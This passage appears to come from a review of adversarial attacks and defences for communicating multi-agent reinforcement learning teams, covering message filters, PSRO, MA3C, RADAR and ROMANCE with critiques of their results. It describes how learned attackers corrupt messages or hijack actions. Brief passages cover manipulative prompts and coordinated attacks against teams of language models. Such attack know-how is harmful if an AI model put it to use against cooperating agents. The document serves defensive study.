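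The filter sits between the senders and the step that combines their messages, and it works in two stages. An anomaly detector first estimates the probability that each message is malicious, then decides at random, with that probability, whether to treat it as malicious. A reconstructor then replaces each suspect message with its best guess at the honest version. Training combines three aims:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big] + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log h(y \mid m)\big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat m - g(m)\|^2\big]$$

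Here $\tilde r_t$ is the team's reward with the filter running, $y$ labels message $m$ as malicious or honest, $h(y \mid m)$ is the probability the detector assigns to the correct label, $g(m)$ is the repaired message and $\hat m$ is the honest version. The researchers have the labels and honest versions only because they placed the attacker in the simulator themselves. They added the labels because a detector trained on reward alone can get stuck on a poor solution when so many messages are possible. The reconstructor is also trained to leave honest messages unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

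Once deployed, the filter has no labels, so it has to recognise false messages by features it learned from one attacker. The reconstructor is similarly limited because it works only from the suspect message. It can restore whatever honest content the message still holds, or undo a distortion it has seen before. Undoing a known distortion is a more elaborate version of inverting the bit.

The filter worked well against the attacker it trained on. In the two CommNet tasks, the attacker did little harm while it was sending random noise at the start, but after training it cut the team's return by 40% and 33%. Xue and colleagues then stopped the attacker's learning and trained the filter, and the return rose back towards its pre-attack level. The filter needed both its detector and its reconstructor. The team did poorly when the researchers replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator,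 or the detector with a random choice of which agent's message to repair.

TarMAC's success rates, meanwhile, were as follows.

| Traffic task | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one junction, up to 5 cars | 99.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Hard: four junctions, up to 20 cars | 94.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

The filter recovered a little under three-quarters of the loss in both tasks. The result for the hard task is weak, however, because the 95% margins on its last two figures are about 7 and 8 points, larger than the 6-point drop the attack caused. In the StarCraft tasks, the attack sharply reduced NDQ's win rate, and the filter brought it back to around 60% in one task and 55% in the other.

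### The attacker trains against the filter

Xue and colleagues next froze the filter and let the attacker train again. The team's return on CommNet gradually fell by around 30% in the task without a penalty for failed catches and by around 20% in the task with one. NDQ's win rate also dropped significantly. They concluded that a single filter is "brittle", which seems right because a defence that had nearly undone the attack lost much of its value without any change in the task or the team.

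The filter still gave some protection against the retrained attacker. If the team's return started close to its level before the attack, the team kept about 70% of that level in one task and 80% in the other, compared with 60% and 67% without a filter. The filter would then have prevented about a quarter of the damage in the first task and two-fifths in the second. This is only a rough estimate. Xue and colleagues stopped the first attacker when the return reached a preset threshold, 23 in the first task and 20 in the second, so a longer attack might have hurt the undefended team more.

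Learned attackers also did better than fixed ones in a different field, the defence of simulated computer networks. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trained attackers against existing defenders. All of the trained attackers lowered the defenders' reward significantly more than fixed attackers did.

An attacker with full knowledge of the team may not need to retrain. Standen and colleagues calculate each disturbance directly from the victim's network, because training an attacker by reinforcement learning can take far more computing and produces one that works on only one target. If the team's network changes, the attacker can run the same calculation on the new one. One version pushes the victim towards the action it rates worst, and a second weighs each action by how much worse it is than the best, so that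 the attack doesn't merely move the victim from one good action to another. The attacker also uses the calculation to choose which messages to alter, which robot to deceive and when to strike. These methods made the attack more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested. The random yes-or-no decisions in a filter like Xue and colleagues' would probably make the calculation harder.

### Keeping the old opponents

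The listener in the bit game keeps cycling between strategies because it trains only against the latest attacker and forgets the earlier ones. If it trained against an even mixture of the attacker that flips and the one that doesn't, it would learn to use its sensor and keep using it. Policy-space response oracles, the remedy Xue and colleagues used, build such a mixture automatically. *UC-PSRO* (2026) describes the method as generalising two older ideas, double-oracle methods and fictitious self-play, to the large neural networks of deep reinforcement learning.

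The method keeps a set of policies for each side and repeats four steps:

1. Play every defender in the set against every attacker and record the average returns in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each side picks one policy, and find the best mixture for each side.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
4. Add both to their sets and start again, stopping when neither new policy adds anything or the time runs out.

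The second step is a small calculation. If $U_{ij}$ is the return when defender $i$ meets attacker $j$, the defenders' best mixture $\sigma$ solves

$$\max_{\sigma,\, v}\; v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_i \sigma_i U_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every attacker } j$$

where the probabilities $\sigma_i$ add up to 1. The number $v$ is the return that the mixture guarantees against any attacker in the table. When each side's mixture is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither side gains by changing.

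In the bit game, with the 70% sensor and unlimited flipping, the method needs only a few rounds. The listener starts by following the bit, and the attacker starts by leaving it alone. The attacker's best response is to flip every time, so that policy joins its set. The listener's best response to constant flipping is to invert the bit, which gives each side two policies. Both should now mix evenly, and the listener earns 0.5. The listener's best response to an attacker that flips half the time is to use its sensor, and adding that policy completes the table.

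| Listener's policy | Attacker never flips | Attacker always flips |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the bit | 1 | 0 |
| Invert the bit | 0 | 1 |
| Use own sensor | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The listener's best mixture is now to use the sensor every time. This guarantees a return of at least 0.7 against any attacker, and no other listener can guarantee more, so the process stops at the correct answer. It would not have reached that answer without the inverting listener, even though the final listener never inverts.

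In R-MACRL, the version built by Xue and colleagues, the defenders are message filters and the attackers are malicious senders. Each new filter trains with the labels and honest messages described above, but against a mixture of attackers instead of one, so its training covers more than one way of lying. The finished defence is a mixture of filters, so the attacker can't tailor its messages to one known filter.

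Their game doesn't quite fit the theory, in which a Nash equilibrium has a guaranteed value because the attacker's gain is exactly the team's loss. Each new attacker is also penalized slightly for changing messages, and each new filter is also rewarded for matching the labels. The new policies are therefore best responses to slightly different goals from the one recorded in the table. With such small weights this may not matter much, though it depends on the scale of the messages and rewards.

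### How much the mixture gained

Xue and colleagues compared the mixture with an ordinary filter, a single filter trained without the game. The table gives the team's average return, where higher is better. Returns in the traffic tasks are negative because cars lose points for time and collisions.

| System and task | One attacker: mixture | One attacker: ordinary filter | Two attackers: mixture | Two attackers: ordinary filter |
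|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, failed catches free | 41.75 | 40.74 | 41.64 | 41.25 |
| CommNet, failed catches penalised | 35.38 | 31.91 | 36.83 | 35.27 |
| TarMAC, easy | -4.08 | -4.24 | -0.70 | -0.80 |
| TarMAC, hard | -9.33 | -9.80 | -0.90 | -1.00 |
| NDQ, three exploding units | 12.36 | 11.32 | 12.14 | 11.46 |
| NDQ, Overseer and two teammates | 17.70 | 16.33 | 17.72 | 16.77 |
| NDQ, four exploding units | not tested | not tested | 15.86 | 15.50 |
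| NDQ, Overseer and three teammates | not tested | not tested | 18.39 | 17.03 |

The mixture did better in all 14 comparisons. With one attacker, its gain on CommNet and NDQ ranged from about 2% to 11%, and the 95% margins of the two methods never overlapped. The evidence is weaker with two attackers, because the margins overlapped in both CommNet tasks and in two of the four NDQ tasks. Xue and colleagues created the last two tasks, with four agents each, because two attackers in a team of three leave only one honest member.

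How well these figures measure robustness depends on which attackers the filters faced. Xue and colleagues fill in the game's table by playing each filter in one set against the attackers in the other, so the mixture's score appears to be its average against attackers from its own training. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which attackers the ordinary filter faced. If they came from the same set, the mixture had already trained against them and the ordinary filter mostly had not. The paper also omits the size of the final sets and whether the ordinary filter had as much training in total.

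Most importantly, Xue and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the final mixture. They had run that test on the single filter, and built the mixture because the filter failed. The comparison therefore shows that the mixture does better on average against a collection of known attackers, but not how far a new attacker could reduce its performance. The gain of a few per cent also can't be compared with the earlier falls of 30% and 20%.

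The attackers in this comparison may not have been very strong. In the task without a penalty, the CommNet team's return fell by 40% to the threshold of 23, so it was about 38 before the attack. In the other task, it fell by 33% to 20, so it was about 30 before. The ordinary filter's scores in the table, 40.74 and 31.91, are higher than these pre-attack returns for the same tasks. If all these returns are on the same scale, the attackers did the ordinary filter no visible harm, whereas an attacker trained specifically against such a filter had cut the return by 30%.

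The results for two attackers are odd in a similar way. Xue and colleagues ran six tasks with both one attacker and two, and the ordinary filter scored higher against two in all six. In the hard traffic task, its return rose from -9.80 to -1.00. A second attacker should not help the team, so either the two experiments measured the return differently or some of the attackers had learned badly. The comparisons between the two methods may still hold within each experiment, but the returns aren't a reliable measure of how much damage the attackers can do.

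### Attackers outside the set

Even a perfect solution to the table would cover only the attackers in it. The inequality for a single fixed attacker carries over to the set $A$ of attackers collected during training, with $B$ again standing for all the attackers within the budget:

$$\min_{\phi \in A} J(\sigma, \phi) \;\ge\; \min_{\phi \in B} J(\sigma, \phi)$$

The left side is what the table guarantees and the right side is what the team needs, and nothing in the table limits the gap between them. Suppose the attacker's training in the bit game had found only two policies, never flipping and flipping one bit in ten. The table's solution would be to follow the bit, with a guaranteed return of 0.9, but an attacker that flips every bit would reduce that return to 0.

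The method is meant to close this gap by searching for a better attacker in every round. If each search found the true best response, a search that turned up nothing new would prove that the gap was zero. The older double-oracle method can solve games this way when they are small enough for exact calculation. A search that trains a neural network can't prove this, because it may fail either when the defence is good or when the attacker gets stuck in training.

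How easily an attacker gets stuck depends partly on its reward. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, one learned attacker lowered the defenders' reward but had no explicit reward for progress towards its own objective. It succeeded less often than attackers that had one. The researchers also trained each attacker four times and kept the best, which is sensible when the aim is to find the worst case.

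Other attackers are missing from training because the designers ruled them out. Xue and colleagues assume that malicious agents don't communicate or cooperate with one another, reasoning that this keeps them hidden. Tu and colleagues had already found that attackers do more damage when they optimise their messages together. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) found the same among teams of language models that exchange text. When malicious agents coordinated and adjusted their strategy over several rounds, the team's success rate fell further than when they acted independently, by a relative 5.34%. The difference is modest, but a defence that assumes independent attackers has not been trained against coordinated ones.

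An attacker may also leave the messages alone and instead tamper with agents' observations and actions, which a message filter cannot repair. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defences like that of Xue and colleagues are effective against the attacks they target but often do not protect against a breakdown in how agents depend on one another. Their attacker divides the team into two groups, hides the parts of one group's observations that reveal most about the other, and alters actions so that the groups stop coordinating.

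Changing the number of attackers can be enough to defeat a defence based on game theory. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considered PATROL, which models the contest as a game between one victim and one adversary with opposed goals. PATROL worked in that setting when the defender knew about the attacker's agent in advance. According to the paper, it collapsed against retrained attackers when their density changed. This is only indirect evidence about message filters, because these attackers harm their victims through their behaviour instead of false messages, and because the paper's aim was to show that its own attack is hard to stop.

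### Work since the filter

*UC-PSRO* applies the method to simulated swarms in an adversarial game, and degrades the communication channel during training to prepare the policies for poor communication. That should help the swarm cope when its radios fail. But no opponent learns which messages to corrupt, so the result doesn't show whether a population of filters can withstand a new attacker.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, change the message format instead. They note that robust communication methods often add extra stages, which make training and deployment require more resources. In their system, each fact in a message, such as the position of an enemy, becomes a long vector built from random vectors that barely overlap. Adding these fact vectors together gives a message from which a receiver can still recover the separate facts, even after noise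 has distorted it. The system outperformed rival methods under various kinds of noise. A captured teammate poses a different problem, because it could encode a false position as cleanly as a true one, and the receiver would recover that false position intact.

The closest match to the missing test comes from quantum cryptography. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) studies two parties trying to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. A learned defender decides whether to continue or abort. The attacker and defender train in turn, each against a frozen opponent, much like the scout's attacker and the listener. After the last round, the defender stays frozen and a new attacker trains against it.

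The researchers also distinguished real cycling from chance, since two training runs against the same opponent can end differently. They measured how strongly each round's result correlated with the next. In the bit game, cycling would make the listener's policy alternate between following and inverting from one round to the next, giving a correlation close to -1, while random differences between runs would give a value near 0. They also retrained the defender several times against a single frozen attacker to see how much its decisions varied between runs. The two sides did not converge, which is the result given in the paper's title.

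Training against attackers that keep learning may still be better than training against a fixed list of attacks. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) compared the two for teams of language models, using written prompts meant to manipulate them that came either from attackers learning alongside the team or from a fixed pool. The success rate of an attack called NetSafe was 12% lower against the team that had faced learning attackers, and this team also did up to 4% better on ordinary tasks. The learning attackers' prompts grew more varied during training, so the team's advantage may have come from that variety as much as from the attackers' ability to adapt.

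## Does training against many attackers work better than training against one?

The listener that learned to invert every bit had overfitted, meaning that its policy worked only against the attacker it had trained with. Training against several attackers at once should prevent this, because no single trick works against all of them. Xue and colleagues calculated which mixture of attackers was worst for the team. A simpler method draws one attacker at random for each practice run, so that the team learns to do well on average against the population $P$:

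$$\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\phi \in P} J(\theta, \phi)$$

An average depends heavily on which attackers are in the population. Suppose the population has 15 attackers that never flip the bit and five that always do. The listener averages 0.75 by following the bit, slightly more than the 0.7 it gets from its own sensor, so it learns to follow the bit and scores 0 against the five that flip it. If the population had one attacker of each kind, following the bit would average only 0.5, and the listener would learn to use its sensor. Training against 20 attackers can therefore prepare a team less well than training against two, if most of the 20 are nearly identical.

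### How MA3C builds its population

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to messages. In its system, MA3C, the attacker can alter every message at every step, each in a different way. If each of $N$ agents sends every other agent a message of $d$ numbers per step, the attacker has to choose $N(N-1)d$ disturbances at once, which is hard to learn for all but small teams.

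MA3C splits this job among $N$ virtual attackers, one for each sender. Virtual attacker $i$ sees what agent $i$ observes and chooses a disturbance $\xi_{ij}$ for each message that agent $i$ sends to a teammate $j$:

$$\hat m_{ij} = m_{ij} + \xi_{ij}$$

All the virtual attackers receive the same reward, the negative of the team's reward, so they form a cooperative team of their own. A shared critic scores their combined disturbances during training, as in the centralised training of ordinary robot teams. On two tasks, this arrangement did more damage than a single network that chose every disturbance, and both did much more damage than random noise.

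The attack budget $\epsilon$ caps the sum of the absolute changes to a message. In most tasks the attacker must use the whole budget every time. Yuan and colleagues relaxed this rule for one task whose messages are single numbers, because otherwise the attacker could only have added or subtracted exactly $\epsilon$.

To keep the population varied, MA3C compares attackers by how the team behaves under each one. The team plays ten runs under each attacker, and an encoder network turns the record of each run into a vector. The average of the ten vectors describes the attacker. The encoder is trained together with a second network that predicts the next state of the game from the current state and the description, so the description has to capture how the team tends to behave under that attack.

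The population holds 20 attackers, ordered by age. Each update has four steps:

1. Pick a quarter of the attackers at random and train them further against the current team, which produces five new attackers.
2. For each new attacker, find the existing one with the closest description.
3. If the two are further apart than a set threshold, admit the new attacker and discard the oldest in the population.
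4. If they are closer than that, keep whichever does the team more damage and discard the other.

After ten updates, the team trains against one attacker drawn at random from the population for each run. The two phases alternate 6 to 30 times, depending on the task.

The third step is a weak point because it discards attackers by age, even if they are still dangerous. Ten updates produce 50 new attackers, which could in principle replace all 20 before the team trains again. The team could then forget how to handle an early attack, and the cycle from the bit game could return over a longer period.

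The method does find varied attacks. Yuan and colleagues trained a population of attackers against a fixed team in the StarCraft II task that pairs the Overseer with two fighting units called Roaches. One attacker caused a Roach to wander off, leaving its partner to fight alone. Another corrupted the Overseer's messages so that both Roaches headed for a false location, and a third kept the units passive during the battle.

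### Results against new attackers

Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C on three kinds of task. In Hallway, agents start at random places in separate corridors and must reach the goal at the same time. In StarCraft, an Overseer guides either two Roaches against four enemies or ten exploding Banelings against one. In Gold Panner, three agents start in different regions of a grid. Only one can see the gold, but all three must pick it up together. In these tests, the agents broadcast what they observe.

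They compared MA3C with four other ways of training the team:

- with no attacker at all;
- with random noise in the messages;
- against one learning attacker and a pool of its own past versions;
- against a population without the diversity rule.

The last of these is close to an older method for single agents called RAP, whose attackers differ only in their random starting weights.

The table shows how often each team succeeded against learned attackers that it had not met in training. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation, and each result comes from five training runs.

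| Task | Trained against nobody | Trained against random noise | Trained against one attacker and its past versions | Trained against population without diversity rule | Trained with MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, two corridors | 0.09 ± 0.19 | 0.61 ± 0.37 | 0.63 ± 0.42 | 0.57 ± 0.39 | 0.91 ± 0.22 |
| Hallway, three corridors | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.88 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
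| Overseer, two Roaches | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Overseer, ten Banelings | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Gold Panner, four regions | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| Gold Panner, nine regions | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.11 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

MA3C had the best score, or tied for it, in every task. It did much better than no defence in every task except Baneling, where the attack barely worked. MA3C also beat the other methods with two communication systems that Xue and colleagues had tested, NDQ in the Roach task and TarMAC in a traffic task. MA3C was also compared with a defence that combines decisions based on different subsets of the messages, but this comparison was less even because that defence assumes most messages are honest.

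The advantage over training against a single attacker is less consistent, and is clear only in the Roach task, where MA3C succeeded 67% of the time and the team trained against one attacker and its past versions succeeded 28% of the time. In the two-corridor Hallway, MA3C scored 0.91 to the other team's 0.63, but results varied so much between runs that the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. The spread of 0.22 is also slightly larger than is possible for five averages with a mean of 0.91 and none above 1, so it may include variation between the test attackers, or one of the figures may be wrong. MA3C also did better in the three-corridor version, but by a smaller margin and with similar uncertainty.

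In Gold Panner, the two methods have the same average scores and spreads to two decimal places on both maps, although their scores differ in the other test conditions. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error would produce the same result, so these ties are weaker evidence than they appear.

### What a pool of past attackers adds

Yuan and colleagues saved copies of the attacker as it learned and trained the team against all of them, so the team kept practising against tricks that the attacker had since abandoned. They added this pool to strengthen their single-attacker baseline, since a team that trains only against the latest version may overfit to it. The pool is the most direct test of whether a team benefits from accumulated experience of an attacker, a possibility Wu and colleagues raised after attacking robots in the laboratory.

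In the Roach task, training against the pool of saved attackers barely helped. The team won 84% of its games when nobody interfered, but under attack it did about as well as a team that had never faced an attacker (0.28 and 0.26). Training with random noise instead gave 0.51. A likely explanation is that the saved attackers all descended from one another and exploited the same weakness, while the test attackers exploited others. In Gold Panner, by contrast, the pool seems to have been enough.

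These results can't show how much the past versions contributed, because no team trained against a single attacker without the pool. That comparison would have separated the benefit of training against old attackers from the benefit of training against any learning attacker.

Training against more attackers without a diversity rule doesn't seem to help either. In the table from Yuan and colleagues, the population without that rule beat the single attacker and its pool in two tasks, lost in three and tied in the Baneling task. They nonetheless write that both population methods, with and without the rule, did better than the single attacker, and they take this as evidence for using a population.

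Variety among the attackers appears to matter more. Adding the diversity rule raised the score from 0.54 to 0.67 in the Roach task and from 0.68 to 0.81 in the smaller Gold Panner map. Both gains are large compared with the spread between runs. How MA3C measures variety also matters. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simpler one that averages over all the moments of a run, the Gold Panner scores fell to 0.73 and 0.70, close to the scores without the diversity rule.

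Of the settings varied on the smaller Gold Panner map, population size made the least difference, and five attackers worked well. Using untrained attackers with random weights gave poor protection, so the attackers do have to learn. Setting the diversity threshold too high also hurt performance, because MA3C then admitted attackers for being unusual even if they did little damage. But this is one of the maps where training against a single attacker and its past versions did as well as MA3C, so the results may not indicate how many attackers a harder task requires.

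### The cost when nobody attacks

Training under attack can make a team worse at its ordinary task. The next table gives each team's success rate with honest messages, then with messages disturbed by random noise.

| Trained against | Hallway, two corridors | Hallway, three corridors | Overseer, two Roaches | Overseer, ten Banelings | Gold Panner, four regions | Gold Panner, nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
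| Nobody | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Random noise | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| One attacker and its past versions | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| Population without diversity rule | 0.98 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
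| MA3C | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.80 |

Without attacks, MA3C scored 6 points below the ordinary team in one Hallway task and 3 points below in the other. Elsewhere, the difference was negligible or favoured MA3C. Training against one attacker and its past versions lowered attack-free success in Hallway much more, from 1.00 to 0.52 in one task and 0.67 in the other. The standard deviations were 0.48 and 0.47, which means some of the trained teams succeeded nearly every time and others nearly always failed.

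In the three-corridor task, teams trained against one attacker and its past versions succeeded more often under attack (88%) than with honest messages (67%). The spreads imply that at least one of the five trained teams almost always failed with honest messages, and that none fell much below 60% under attack. If the same five teams took both tests, at least one almost always failed unless an attacker was tampering with its messages.

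A listener that inverts every bit behaves this way. A Hallway message is a single number, so a listener can easily correct for an attacker that usually shifts it in the same direction, but the same correction spoils an honest message. As Yuan and colleagues describe the training, every run includes an attacker, so honest messages are unfamiliar to the listener. Training against a population of attackers without the diversity rule led to the same problem, with 66% success on honest messages and 96% under attack. MA3C avoided it, with 97% and 98%, perhaps because no single correction works against a varied population. Including some attack-free runs in the training might solve the problem with less computation, but the study didn't test this.

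Training with random noise takes the least compute and barely reduced performance when messages weren't corrupted. It also prepared the Hallway teams for noise better than MA3C did. But it gave poor protection against learned attacks, and success fell to 13% in the three-corridor task.

A designer can't detect these weaknesses from scores measured without attacks, since the undefended Hallway teams scored perfectly until they were attacked. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also found, across more than 82,620 experiments, that policies tuned to cooperate well in ideal simulations often lose robustness under uncertain conditions.

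### Which attackers the teams faced

What we can conclude from the attacked scores depends on where the test attackers came from. According to the paper's appendix, Yuan and colleagues trained one additional population of attackers with MA3C. They divided its training into five stages, sampled four attackers from each, and averaged a team's results against all 20. They don't report which team this population trained against.

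The description suggests that every defended team faced the same 20 attackers. If so, these attackers were fixed and had not been trained to exploit the particular team they faced. The test is still harder than reusing attackers from the team's own training, because it shows whether protection carries over to new opponents. But it doesn't show how the MA3C team would perform against an attacker trained specifically to exploit it. Xue and colleagues found the weakness in their message filter by training an attacker against it.

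The choice of test attackers may also have favoured MA3C. They came from the same algorithm that produced its training opponents, so they may have resembled those opponents more than the baseline's single attacker. Some came from early in training, when attackers tend to be weaker. The average score also doesn't show the worst case, since a team that always lost to one of the 20 attackers and always beat the other 19 would score 0.95.

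Yuan and colleagues did not freeze a finished MA3C team and train new attackers against it. That test would have needed little new setup, because they ran the same procedure on a team trained without attacks, in a separate experiment to check that the attackers could learn.

### Stronger attacks and longer training

A real attacker may exceed the disturbance limit used in training. Yuan and colleagues tested the trained teams against disturbances up to eight times that limit in the Roach task and four times in the smaller Gold Panner map. Every method got worse as the disturbances grew. In the Roach task, MA3C had the highest win rate at every size tested, so its protection weakened gradually beyond the training limit. These attackers came from the same procedure as before, so the same doubts apply.

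Teams also retrained under much larger disturbances, five times the original limit in the three-corridor Hallway and seven and a half times in Gold Panner. Teams that had trained with MA3C adapted better than both new teams and teams that had previously trained without attacks. The second comparison shows that the benefit didn't come merely from already knowing the task. This head start could help a robot team that can return to the simulator after meeting a new attacker, even if its original defence fails.

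MA3C was trained against attacks on every message at once. It did even better when the attacker could reach only some of the messages, with success rates of 0.81 in the Roach task and 0.86 on the smaller Gold Panner map.

All this takes much more computing. The table gives the training times on the Gold Panner maps. Each method used the same number of training samples and ran under the same machine load.

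| Training method | Four regions | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 9 hours | 8.5 hours |
| One attacker and its past versions | 1 day 6 hours | 1 day 5 hours |
| MA3C | 5 days 3 hours | 4 days 13 hours |

MA3C took about 13 times as long as ordinary training and about four times as long as training against one attacker. If the ties on these maps are real, the extra three to four days gave no measurable protection there. In the Roach task, similar extra time may have been well worth it, since training against one attacker did nothing. Nobody can yet tell in advance which tasks will benefit from the longer training.

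### Practising with hostile teammates

Researchers had already trained teams against varied opponents when the danger was a teammate's behaviour rather than its messages. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a factory in which four or eight agents carry out tasks at a grid of machines. The agents move along conveyor belts and must stay out of one another's way. They see each other's positions but send no messages.

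The training scheme, ARTS, keeps two versions of every agent, one that works for the team and one that earns the negative of the team's reward. Each run replaces randomly chosen agents with their hostile versions. The hostile agents know who is on which side, but the working agents don't, so they have to learn policies that work whoever is hostile. Phan and colleagues fixed the hostile share at none, a quarter, a half or three-quarters for each training run, and also tried an extreme version with only one working agent.

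The researchers trained each version 50 times, then paired working agents from one run with hostile agents from another. This tests whether a team learned something general or only adapted to the opponents it trained with. Teams trained without hostile agents completed at most half of their agents' work when three-quarters of the team turned hostile. Teams trained with that share of hostile agents did much better. With eight agents, one version kept its completion rate above 60% even when half the team or more was hostile.

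The drawback was that the working agents became too cautious. Hostile agents in this factory try to block the others' paths, so the working agents learned to avoid everyone. They then did worse alongside new teammates that were fully cooperative. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the agents' inability to tell cooperative agents from hostile ones. A robot that receives messages from unidentified attackers could similarly start to disregard useful information from honest teammates.

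Training against the strongest possible opposition didn't produce the best teams. In the extreme version, the single working agents learned slightly faster than the rest at first, but their performance later deteriorated, and they did poorly in all the tests. Their opponents were among the best at exposing weaknesses in other teams, so the best opponents for testing a team may be too strong for training one.

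In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) removed the need to choose the share of hostile agents in advance. Their method, RADAR, draws a new share at random for each phase of training and updates the working and hostile agents in turn. This changes the team's size, but most shared critics require a fixed number of agents. RADAR instead estimates the value of a team's actions as the sum of one estimate per agent, which works for any number of agents.

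Randomizing the share of hostile agents matters because the best fixed share depends on the task. In a factory with four agents, training without hostile agents worked better on average than training with half the team hostile. With 16 agents, the order was reversed. RADAR came first or second in all the factory tests without any tuning of the share.

For their main comparison, Phan and colleagues tested every method with the same sets of cooperative and hostile agents, prepared in advance. The tests covered the factory and a predator-prey game, each with a smaller and a larger team. Phan and colleagues reported the result in the worst test case, whereas Yuan and colleagues averaged over their attackers. RADAR had the best worst-case result in three of the four settings and roughly matched ordinary methods in the smaller predator-prey game. With unfamiliar but cooperative partners, it did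 slightly worse than ordinary methods in three settings and better in the 16-agent factory.

Phan and colleagues tested every method against a shared set of opponents so that each would face equally difficult ones and testing would take less computing. Earlier tests usually trained new opponents against each finished team, which is better at finding that team's particular flaws. The worst case Phan and colleagues report is therefore only the worst within their set. The hostile test agents also came from versions of RADAR with fixed shares, so RADAR, like MA3C, faced opponents from its own family of methods.

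### Evolved attackers that take over actions

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were concerned that even a team trained against a population of attackers may overfit to the current attackers and forget the kinds of attack it met earlier. Their method, ROMANCE, introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, keeps an archive of strong and varied attackers produced during training and selects the team's opponents from it.

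These attackers take control of an agent for a step and always force it to make the move that its own network rates worst, so they only have to learn whom to attack and when. They can attack only a limited number of times in each run, since an unlimited attacker could destroy the team. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues prove that, against a fixed team, choosing whom to attack and when is an ordinary single-agent decision problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for the best attacker.

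A limited supply of attacks brings its own difficulty, because an attacker may use them all at the start. ROMANCE discourages this by penalising the attacker for departing from a reference policy that rarely attacks. It also builds variety into the attackers' training objective:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{opt}(\phi_j) - \alpha\, L_{div}$$

Training minimizes $L$. $L_{opt}(\phi_j)$ is the error in attacker $j$'s estimates of how much damage each choice will do, and reducing it makes the attacker more effective. $L_{div}$ measures how differently the $n$ attackers choose their victims in the same situations, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. MA3C instead trains each attacker only to do damage and applies its diversity rule afterwards, when choosing which attackers to keep.

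On several StarCraft maps, ROMANCE showed "comparable or better robustness and generalization ability than other baselines", according to its abstract. The paper doesn't test attacks on messages, so its results are evidence about training against varied opponents in general and don't show that a team could resist false information.

ROMANCE was still a standard point of comparison in 2026. Lee and colleagues compared their defence with it and with teams trained in other ways, including one trained on the attack from *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They also included ERNIE, which doesn't use a population of attackers and instead trains each agent so that a small change in what it observes can't greatly change what it does. The attacks in this comparison force agents into particular moves or distort their observations. A distorted observation,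 like a false message, gives an agent wrong information about the world, but the attacker doesn't have to tamper with messages between teammates.

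## Can changing whom the robots talk to make the team harder to attack?

The teams described so far mostly kept the same links and learned to treat incoming messages differently. A team can also change its links so that the same information reaches a robot by several routes and an attacker has to interfere with more of them.

The number of links a robot needs depends on whether the attacker can only block messages or can also change them. Suppose several scouts see the correct site and each sends the listener one bit over its own link, while an attacker controls up to $c$ of these links. If the attacker can only block messages, $c+1$ links are enough (two when $c=1$), because at least one correct bit gets through. If it can flip bits, the listener needs $2c+1$ links (three when $c=1$) so that correct bits always outnumber false ones in a majority vote.

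### Why messages concentrate on a few links

Broadcasting everything uses a lot of bandwidth, so newer systems let each agent learn whom to talk to. Ma, Wang and colleagues examined two of these systems in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*. An agent in T2MAC weighs the strength and relevance of each link, while an agent in I2C estimates how much another agent affects its own choices. They report that 30% of T2MAC's links accounted for nearly 70% of the communication among nine agents in StarCraft II. They attribute this concentration to training that gets stuck on a workable scheme before it finds a better one.

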